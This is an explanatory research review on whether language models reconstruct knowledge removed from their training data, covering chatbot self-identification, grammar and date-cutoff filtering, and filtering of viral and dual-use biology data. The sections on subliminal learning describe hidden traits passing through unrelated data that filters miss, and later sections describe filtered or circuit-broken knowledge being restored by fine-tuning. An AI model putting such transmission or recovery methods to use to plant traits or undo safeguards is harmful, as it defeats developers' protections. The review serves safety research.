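The researchers invented three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", always incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the three, with no examples of them in conversation. They then gave each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one chatbot's behaviour, and asked the model what its name was and how it behaves.

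After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it already did so 49% of the time with no earlier replies, so the German made an answer it already favoured more likely. GPT-4o showed no similar result for the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowel-initial words made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini didn't make the inference for any of the three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but they could see the behaviour in the conversation.

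A second experiment put the behaviour into the training data as well. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with a vowel, from 30–40% in the first round to more than 90% in the last. A model that had already learned the chatbot descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while a model without the descriptions reached that level only after all seven. The descriptions therefore made the behaviour easier to learn, but the model didn't reliably identify itself as Axolotl. Its tendency to do so rose at first, then fell below its starting level by the sixth round, perhaps because the later training made it forget the descriptions.

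This is weak evidence for abduction, with one success among three chatbots. It does show that documents in the training data can affect what a model learns later, even if the model can't state what it has inferred from them.

### Many harmless pieces

A short list of details can identify one person even when millions of people share each detail. If each is true of half the population and independent of the others, 33 are enough to single out one person in 8 billion, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Real details are rarely so independent, and a model would also need information about whom they fit.

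*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six historical figures, including Hitler, Oppenheimer and Ayn Rand. Betley and colleagues' work on how narrow fine-tuning can change a model's general behaviour inspired the test. For each figure, the researchers put 90 to 102 biographical questions and answers in the prompt without giving the name, then asked who the person was, along with follow-up questions such as who their doctor was. OLMo3-32B, an open model with published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training), named Hitler about 90% of the time once it had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

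Wen and colleagues describe each detail as generic, but their examples include a dog called Blondi, which identifies Hitler to anyone who knows the name of his dog. The details were also all in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can recognise someone from a collected list, which is much easier than assembling the list from scattered training documents.

OLMo3-32B's accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next, while its performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues saw similar swings when they fine-tuned different checkpoints on city and function tasks like those above. A developer who tests a single checkpoint and finds no inference therefore can't assume that the next one won't make it.

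A model's answers can also change after fine-tuning in ways that look like inference but aren't. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour teams from coastal American states and another to favour teams from the South, using about 100 examples for each. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Both models' political answers changed considerably, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction.

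There was no comparison model trained on politically neutral preferences, so the change may come from teaching a model to express any opinions at all. It may also be partly noise. When asked to explain a rating on abortion, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." If the models had inferred politics from sport, their answers should have moved apart in the direction Terry predicted.

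### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models can also pick up traits that a reader could not infer from the training data. In subliminal learning, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which a teacher that prefers owls writes sequences of whole numbers, and a student trained on those sequences comes to prefer owls too.

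The original explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes those weights by a small amount d to make the teacher. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the starting model's output by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. If a student with the original weights trains to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its first step is approximately

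ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains how this can alter answers on other subjects: the same weights process both the numbers and the questions about animals, so an update made for one can affect the other.

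In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026), a student model trained on random noise inherited its teacher's ability to recognise handwritten digits, provided the two had started from the same weights. This makes the difference from deduction especially clear, because random noise contains no evidence of what a 7 looks like. Combining several teachers cancelled the effect, even though each carried a comparable amount of information about the digits and additional evidence would normally make deduction easier.

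The distances in the city experiment are enough to identify Paris, no matter who wrote them down. A student model trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers acquires the teacher's preference by transmission rather than inference. The numbers reflect the teacher's weights, and the student's own weights respond to training in a similar way, but the numbers contain nothing from which the student could infer a preference for owls.

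Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transmission does not require shared starting weights, contrary to what early results suggested. With number data, however, the effect is usually much weaker between different models. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student came from the same small, open Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control did. The median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

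The gap largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of from sampled numbers. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model.

The researchers also made artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of models. The data can therefore contain a statistical signature of the teacher's preference that a filter for mentions of owls wouldn't detect.

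This is a concern for a developer withholding knowledge if the training data include output from a model that still has it. It is unclear how serious the concern is. These experiments passed on preferences for animals, trees and colours, and the ability to recognise digits, but didn't test whether a specific fact, such as a name or a date, could pass the same way.

### What favours reconstruction and what hinders it

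Training rewards a model for predicting its documents, so a hidden value is most likely to end up in the weights when storing it improves many predictions. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps predict its distance from hundreds of other cities, whereas knowing that Russ's wife was born in Showing doesn't help predict the document about Russ's marriage or the one about Hay's birth. Even thirty wordings of each fact taught the models only the two facts, not the connection between them. Reconstruction needs many different observations with a common explanation, and it is easier if that explanation is simple, such as a single place or adding a small number.

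Inference is also easier when the answer is familiar, which is probably why Llama 3 could get from Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to the creator of Scala but not from Russ to Showing. However, familiarity can lead a model to reconstruct something false, as it did in the Ankara test.

Arbitrary facts are harder to infer. Nothing about Camila Flores makes it likely that her child is called Wyatt, so a model has to connect the two through Xavier Ross, Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. The reversal curse adds to the difficulty, because a model that has learned "A is B" often can't get from B back to A. One document leads from Wyatt to Xavier and another from Camila to Xavier, so the model has to use one of these facts backwards whether it is asked about Wyatt's mother or Camila's child. If these are the only traces, a model that answers immediately will probably fail.

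Each extra step adds another chance of failure. Shi's models combined two facts from their original knowledge about half the time. If adding a third fact succeeded equally often, they would complete about a quarter of chains of three facts. The real rate could be higher or lower, but long chains would be reliable only if every step were almost certain to succeed.

Facts that appear only once in the training data are probably the hardest for a model to use, though none of these experiments tests them directly. Balesni and colleagues trained their models on each fact repeatedly or in many wordings so that the models would learn it. A model can't combine facts it hasn't learned, so a quantity that affects the results of hundreds of published experiments would be much harder to withhold than a family relationship implied by two obscure web pages.

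## What do models learn when a whole category of text is removed before pretraining?

Researchers invented or disguised the facts about Russ's wife and City 50337, then planted the evidence for them in fine-tuning data. When a developer instead deletes a category of text from an ordinary corpus before pretraining, the only traces left are those that happen to appear in the remaining text.

A model may still answer questions about a deleted category correctly because the filter missed some copies. It may also have generalised from related material, much as someone who knows many regular English verbs can form the past tense of a new one. Or it may have inferred a specific fact that it couldn't have reached by analogy, as GPT-3.5 did when it identified Paris from a list of distances. Researchers can check for missed copies by retraining with a stricter filter, and for generalisation by retraining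 with the related material also removed.

### Deleting a grammatical construction

Grammar suits such experiments because software can find most sentences that contain a given construction, and even small models learn enough grammar to test. Linguists call examples of a construction direct evidence for it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) defines indirect evidence, the linguistic equivalent of a trace, as information from which a learner has to infer what is grammatical.

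Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, built 15 filters for different grammatical phenomena and applied each to a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 million sentences. One filter targeted sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb has to agree with "sketch" although the nearest noun is the plural "lights". It deleted every sentence whose subject contained a phrase like "of lights", which came to 18.5% of the corpus. The remaining text still had such phrases in other positions and plenty of simpler subjects that agreed with their verbs. A model could combine these two patterns to choose "doesn't" over "don't".

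The researchers preferred to delete too much rather than too little. They also cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences, so that models trained on filtered text wouldn't do worse just because they had seen fewer sentences. They then trained 160 small models, half of them transformers, the design behind today's language models, and half LSTMs, an older design. They tested the models on pairs of nearly identical sentences from the BLiMP benchmark. A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

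*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes this study, reports that transformers trained on filtered text averaged 68.8% on the constructions the filter targeted, 4.6 points below transformers trained on the full corpus. LSTMs scored 66.7%, a drop of 5.4 points. The transformers kept about four-fifths of their advantage over guessing.

Some losses were much larger than those averages. "Only Bill would ever complain" is grammatical, but "Even Bill would ever complain" isn't. Deleting sentences in which a word like "ever" follows "only" removed less than 0.1% of the corpus, but it lowered accuracy on this contrast by 29.3 points for the transformers and 6.9 for the LSTMs. With the filter for "a sketch of lights", the LSTMs lost 23.2 points and the transformers 7.9. Traces that are enough for one kind of model may therefore not be enough for another of about the same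 size. Filtering also tended to narrow the gap between the two sentences' probabilities even when the model still preferred the right one, and accuracy doesn't measure that loss of confidence.

Another chapter of the thesis looks at how models generalise in one of these cases. Words like "ever" and "any" generally belong in sentences where a general statement implies a more specific one. For example, "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies that she didn't eat chocolate cookies, and "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is grammatical. "Mary ate cookies" doesn't imply that she ate chocolate ones, and "Mary ate any cookies" is ungrammatical. The researchers deleted every sentence containing such words and trained LSTMs on the rest, and the models' internal states still distinguished the two kinds of sentence. In a further test, the researchers deleted the words from only one grammatical setting at a time.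 The models judged the words in that setting by the same distinction, which they had learned as a general rule from the remaining text.

### "A beautiful five days"

English normally uses "a" with a singular noun and puts a number before an adjective. The phrase "a beautiful five days" does neither, yet people accept it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) searched a 100-million-word corpus for phrases of this form and found 2,448, in about 0.02% of its utterances. They deleted all of these and trained transformers on the rest.

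To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than each of four corrupted versions. One version swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three each left out the article, the adjective or the number. Random guessing would pass (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of items. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70%, and models trained without any such phrases passed 47%. Models that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero, so short word sequences alone don't explain the result.

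The search could have missed some phrases, although it found 17 of the 18 in a sample that the researchers had labelled by hand. To test how much a model could learn from a few missed copies, they replaced 300 of the real phrases in the full corpus with versions in a scrambled order, such as "ninety whopping a pages", and trained again. The models hardly got better at the scrambled order. This makes missed copies an unlikely explanation for the 47%, but it doesn't quite rule them out. A model might learn more from 300 real copies because, unlike the scrambled ones, they fit the rest of English.

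Replacing all the real phrases with scrambled ones gave a stronger result. Models trained on this corpus passed 37% of the items for the scrambled order, which they had seen more than two thousand times, and about 43% for the real order, which they had never seen. They must have learned the real order from something else in the corpus.

Misra and Mahowald tested several possible sources of indirect evidence by deleting them along with the phrase itself. One group of about 63,000 utterances treats a quantity as a single thing, as in "a few days" or "five miles is a long way to go". Without these utterances, the models gave the unseen phrases a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing text until adjectives and numbers followed "a" or "an" equally often also hurt the models. In the original corpus, adjectives do so about 15 times as often, which may make "a beautiful five" seem more natural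 than "a five beautiful". Deleting a similar amount of text at random did less damage.

Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" look most similar to the removed construction because they have the same order of adjective, number and noun. Deleting nearly 16,000 of them made almost no difference. A developer who searched for traces by similarity would have removed these phrases and left "a few days" in the corpus.

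This is generalisation from related material, some of which the researchers identified. The models had to recognise that a new phrase fits patterns they had learned elsewhere, rather than work out a particular fact, and they did so in some detail. Like people, the models that had never seen the construction gave low scores to "a blue five pencils", in which the adjective describes each pencil rather than the group.

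### Tracing the evidence to individual sentences

Misra and Mahowald had to think of a related construction before they could test it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for the evidence without such a hypothesis. They used Patil and colleagues' 15 filters on the same Wikipedia corpus, and ranked every training sentence with an influence function. This estimates how some measurement f of the model would change if one sentence had been missing from its training:

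f(θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here θ̂ is the trained weights, θ̂₋ᵢ is the weights after training without sentence i, and N is the number of sentences. gᵢ measures how each weight affects the model's error in predicting sentence i, and q measures how each weight affects f. H describes the curvature of the average training error, which affects how far the weights would move. Dai and colleagues chose f to measure the model's error on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so a large positive value means sentence i helped the model tell them apart.

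For a neural network this is a rough approximation, so they checked it by retraining. For each phenomenon, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter had not flagged, about 2.5% of the corpus, and left the flagged sentences in. Accuracy still fell by more than it did after deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in each of five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 points. Deleting the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the chosen sentences weren't simply useful for everything.

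Many of the influential sentences shared part of the construction's structure. One test checks whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" when a clause separates the pronoun from its subject, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One sentence that helped, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the pronoun and the subject but no clause between them.

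For five common phenomena, the researchers also deleted 60,000 sentences that did contain the construction, and this did less harm than deleting the indirect evidence. The comparison is uneven because they chose the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random. They also didn't check the indirect sentences by hand, so some may be direct examples that the filter missed.

The losses were largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned. The contrast between "only" and "even" was an exception. Models scored 82% on it before the targeted removal, which lowered their score by 42 points more than a random deletion did. Patil and colleagues' transformers had also lost heavily on this contrast, so a good score can depend on a small amount of text.

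Dai and colleagues note that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* found generalisation from indirect evidence to be weak, and that other studies found constructions for which it fails altogether. Their own models had only 67 million parameters, and they warn that larger models may draw on different sentences.

### French in an English corpus

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on documents that were meant to be in English, but some French text was missed and stayed in the data. Researchers could get some basic French out of the model with suitable prompts, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* recounts the case as an early example of a model that seemed to know something its training data did not contain.

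The English documents contained scraps of French. In one, the writer admits that he is no genius, then adds what he calls a French saying, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". The sentence names the language and includes a rough English equivalent, so a model could learn some French from it even though a language filter would classify the document as English.

GPT-2 must have been trained on some French, because nothing about English implies that the French for "I am not" is "je ne suis pas". English alone might be enough to guess what "imbecile" means in French, since the two languages share many words. GPT-2 probably generalised from the French in its training data, because memorisation alone would not let it produce new French sentences.

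An observer who hadn't searched the training data might have concluded that GPT-2 worked out French from English. Observers could make the same mistake with any withheld fact that appears in passing in documents on other subjects.

### Models that stop at a date

Some developers remove everything written after a certain date from a model's training data. Historians can use the resulting models to study a period without modern knowledge interfering, and economists can test forecasts with a model whose training data doesn't include the outcome. One of the largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Talkie's developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

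Talkie can nevertheless name the US president in 1936. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a sign that later text leaked into Talkie's training data. Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a well-informed guess is possible, but leaked text is the simpler explanation.

When Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a cut-off of 1913, they found many ways for later text to get into the corpus. It consists mostly of scanned library books, and libraries add ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. Publishers and editors add credits, and scanning adds web addresses. An earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues wrote rules to remove such material but say they can't eliminate leakage completely.

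Fine-tuning after pretraining can also introduce modern knowledge. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on answers from people or other language models, and those answers can reflect events after 1913. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from pre-1913 documents. Each answer could use only words from its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". However, Claude, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and human reviewers then checked them for later knowledge.

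To test the cut-off, the researchers collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how much each description surprised the model. The measure is the number of bits per byte of text:

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Surprise, measured by negative log-likelihood (NLL), rose for events after the cut-off in the historical models but stayed comparatively flat in Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. NLL is higher when a model gives the text a lower probability, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits.

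*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Classical Chinese model with a historical cut-off, points out that such a model's rising surprise on later text has to be compared with a modern model's. Descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict. Even with this control, a historical model's surprise might come from new words such as "television" rather than from the event itself. An average over hundreds of events can also look right when a few facts have leaked.

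Luo and colleagues therefore also asked models to recall individual events and give the year, and counted a correct answer about an event after the cut-off as a leak. That is usually reasonable, but some later events are predictable. Halley's Comet appeared in 1910 and returns about every 76 years, so a model with a 1913 cut-off could calculate that it would return in 1986, or repeat an astronomer's prediction.

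Neither test shows whether a model can reach a discovery made after its cut-off. General relativity would be an obvious test for a model with a 1913 cut-off, since Einstein completed the theory in 1915 and much of the physics and mathematics behind it was already in print. However, much of that work was in German, and TypewriterLM's corpus is English.

The models are also weak, so a failure would mean little. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and Talkie 55.8%, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Part of the gap may come from the modern wording of the questions. Talkie is not especially good even at its own period; *Chronologic* (2026) rates it as only modestly strong at imitating the style of a given decade. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers would have to show that no later physics had leaked into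 the corpus.

A series of models with successive cut-offs might make such a test easier to interpret. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such series, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. If knowledge of a discovery appeared only in versions trained after its publication, the models probably learned about it from their training text. If it appeared in earlier versions, researchers could search just the text added between versions for a leak before concluding that a model had inferred it.

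### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this weakened the model's handling of human viruses and its predictions about them.

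In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes excluded from its pretraining data and improved some of the capabilities that the exclusion was meant to limit. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that no version of Evo 2 had been pretrained with those genomes included. Without one for comparison, nobody could tell how much capability the exclusion had removed or how much the fine-tuning had restored.

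Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing the viral data made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Larger models showed a larger decline on viral proteins. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports the same trend for language models when medical text is filtered from their training data.

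The filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, which suggests some generalisation from non-viral proteins. One benchmark measures the rank correlation between a model's predictions and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, but by only 0.071 between the corresponding filtered ones. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, although the 95% interval is wide (13% to 60%). On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

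Part of that 36% may come from proteins that closely resemble viral ones but aren't labelled as viral, because the filter behind this figure left them in. Maiwald and colleagues also trained models with a stricter filter that removed these proteins. In those models, too, the loss on viral sequences grew with model size, so the similar proteins had not been making up for the missing data.

The researchers then tested narrower filters that removed only some groups of viruses. The performance of 650-million-parameter models fell mainly on the removed groups, and data on other viruses did little to make up for the loss. In the grammar experiments, by contrast, models recovered most of what the filter had deleted. A rule of English agreement applies to millions of sentences, so deleting one construction leaves many other examples of the rule. The protein models seem to have depended much more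 on data from each specific group of viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues found no sign that a larger model could work out from other proteins most of what it would have learned from viral ones. However, they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they tested predictions about viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

Fine-tuning on the excluded data restored nearly all of the lost performance with a modest amount of computation, although larger models needed more. This shows that the exclusion is easy to undo, but not that the models had inferred the missing material, since fine-tuning gave them explicit data. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. The model generalised from this permitted data and its predictions about viral proteins improved, but they remained worse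 than those of an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning.

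## Does filtering dangerous topics keep the knowledge out?

Filtering kept most of a dangerous topic out of the fairly small language models that researchers have tested, but they may still be able to infer some of it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, with and without documents about dual-use biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in questions about the missing topic, but still scored about ten points above chance on multiple-choice questions. Either guessing strategies or inference from the biology left in the training data could explain that result.

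A public test can't include real instructions for a weapon, so the researchers tested proxy knowledge, or harmless knowledge close to a dangerous topic. They used WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of 1,273 four-option questions that subject experts wrote for this purpose. A model with a high score has learned facts from the surrounding research literature, but helping someone do harm may also take abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure.

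### What the filters removed

To build their keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics, then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in papers on general biology. This left 6,178 terms.

The strong filter discarded any document with two or more of the terms. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase, which used 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific and instructional text. The weak filter differed only in the final phase, where the classifier reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

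In labelled test sets, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents on the target topics, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else, depending on the test set. So the strong filter must have removed a lot of ordinary biology, probably including many supporting facts. A filter that deleted only explicit statements would leave more traces, and a model might do better with them than these models did.

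### Two tests that are harder to guess

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues made two subsets to reduce this problem.

For the first, the researchers showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the right option for 405 questions, so the researchers dropped those and kept the remaining 868 as a more robust multiple-choice test.

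The second subset has 1,076 fill-in questions. The researchers give the model each question without the options, then measure the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, adjusting for length. The most probable answer counts as its choice. Guessing still scores 25%, but the model can't compare the options. The researchers left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

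| Model | Robust multiple choice | Fill-in | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filtered models lost less than two points on MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects. On the fill-in questions, they scored within the range expected from guessing. On multiple choice, the strong filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, and the weak filter removed about half. Guessing on 868 questions would rarely give a score more than three points from 25%, so the filtered models did better than guessing.

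The filtered models might have scored lower than the unfiltered one simply because their training data contained fewer biology exam questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with terms from the keyword list. Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model did seem to lack the knowledge.

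### Guessing or inferring?

O'Brien and colleagues attribute unexpectedly good multiple-choice results to test-taking heuristics, such as noticing which option is worded like a correct answer. Their figures lend this explanation considerable support. Three models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55% on the full benchmark. All three got the same 405 questions right, and their scores on the other 868 work out to about 27%, 29% and 34%. The filtered models, which also saw the question text, scored 34% to 35% on those 868. Guessing from the options could therefore account for most, and perhaps all, of the filtered models' margin over chance.

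This comparison isn't exact. The three models were larger and had not gone through the same filtering, so they may be better at spotting a plausible option. But dropping the questions they guessed correctly lowers their scores more than it would lower another model's. The filtered models could also spot plausible options, since they scored 49% and 57% on the 405 dropped questions.

Another experiment also suggests that the filtered models used heuristics. The researchers used 32 practice questions to find a direct change to the models' internal states that produced correct answers. The same change raised the filtered models' scores on other multiple-choice questions, but not on fill-in questions. A change tuned on 32 answers can't contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so it must have helped the models use something already in their weights. If that had been knowledge of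 the missing topic, the fill-in scores should probably have risen too.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models falsehoods, hoping that false beliefs would make the true ones harder to learn. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite papers on the target topics in two ways. One version introduced advanced biology errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other mixed each paper with school-level cell biology, making it nearly nonsensical. They added these documents to the final phase of training.

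Training on the false text often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that text about biology, even when wrong, made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting the papers one at a time produced inconsistent errors, so the models never learned a coherent false account.

If false text can raise a score, the score doesn't measure only knowledge. But the result doesn't rule out inference. For the first version, Claude had instructions to leave common-knowledge biology unchanged, so the rewritten papers still contained true general statements. A model could use those statements to reject an option that conflicts with ordinary biology, even if it had never read the paper behind the question. This would be partial inference from general principles, and a multiple-choice test couldn't distinguish it from good guessing.

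The fill-in test can't rule out partial knowledge in the filtered models because it is less sensitive than the multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that O'Brien and colleagues also tested, scored 52% on the robust multiple-choice questions, nine points more than their unfiltered model, but both scored 36% on the fill-in questions.

Missed copies are a less likely explanation. The researchers tried four combinations of strict and lenient filtering, and multiple-choice scores were 35.4% with the strictest and 35.3% with the most lenient. If missed documents explained the remaining score, stricter filtering should have lowered it. However, all four combinations used the same keyword list, so a document with fewer than two listed terms would have passed every time.

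Heuristics probably explain most of the remaining score, but these tests can't distinguish them from a modest amount of inference. The tests also count correct answers over a whole topic, so inferring one or two specific facts would barely change a model's score.

### How quickly the knowledge comes back

If a filtered model had already inferred much of the missing topic but couldn't express it, a little more training should bring that knowledge out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning their models on the target papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

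Fine-tuning on unrelated text gave a more direct comparison. The researchers applied circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material, to models that had learned the topic. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid this, and the models' scores on the topic recovered. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. The circuit-broken models still had the knowledge in their weights, whereas the filtered models had no comparable knowledge to recover.

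A determined person could still restore the missing knowledge. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens isn't a large amount. They think the harder part would be getting good documents, since the WMDP datasets and benchmarks cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could also still understand the topic when they read about it. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 target papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with having the abstract in the prompt.

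Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and examples in the prompt could make it comply more easily than the unfiltered one. They think this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while complying with a request needs only a certain style of response, which a model can learn from almost any part of its data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrower behaviours. It adds that researchers don't yet fully understand how training data produce a model's capabilities.

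### Removing medicine word by word

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted topic. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text.

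Medical words were widespread, and only about 23% of documents contained none, according to the token classifier. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Removing whole documents therefore discarded a lot of harmless text and still left medical words in the rest.

Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with two ways of filtering tokens. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

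The largest models with any of these filters scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and did not noticeably affect other subjects. When the researchers trained the models to chat and asked them common health questions, another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

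Some of the wrong answers suggest that the models were inferring answers from the text that remained. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as "a lack of heat" and gave temperatures in degrees. The models trained with masking and with document filtering also treated the question as one about temperature. "Cold" has a common non-medical meaning, so the remaining text led them to the wrong answer, much as GPT-3.5's familiarity with Istanbul had misled it about Ankara.

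### How to read a 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford report that removing tokens slowed the largest models' learning of medicine more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. These figures measure effective compute slowdown and don't mean that anyone trained a model for 7,000 times as long.

The calculation starts with a filtered model that used an amount of compute C_f in training and reached a loss of L_f on medical text. Loss is the model's average surprise at each token, so lower is better. The next step is to find C_b, the compute with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The slowdown is

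S = C_f / C_b

To find C_b, the researchers trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss against their compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

L_b = a · C_b^(−α)

where L_b is the unfiltered model's loss and a and α are constants. The researchers then read off the compute at which the unfiltered models' loss would equal L_f.

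The slowdown may be easier to understand as a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, a 7,000-fold slowdown means the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 84 times smaller, with about 22 million parameters. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

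The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extrapolating beyond the models the researchers compared. It is safer to treat that figure as a rough order of magnitude.

The measure also turns modest differences in loss into large multiples, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If α were 0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher than that of an unfiltered model with the same compute, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean one about 19% higher.

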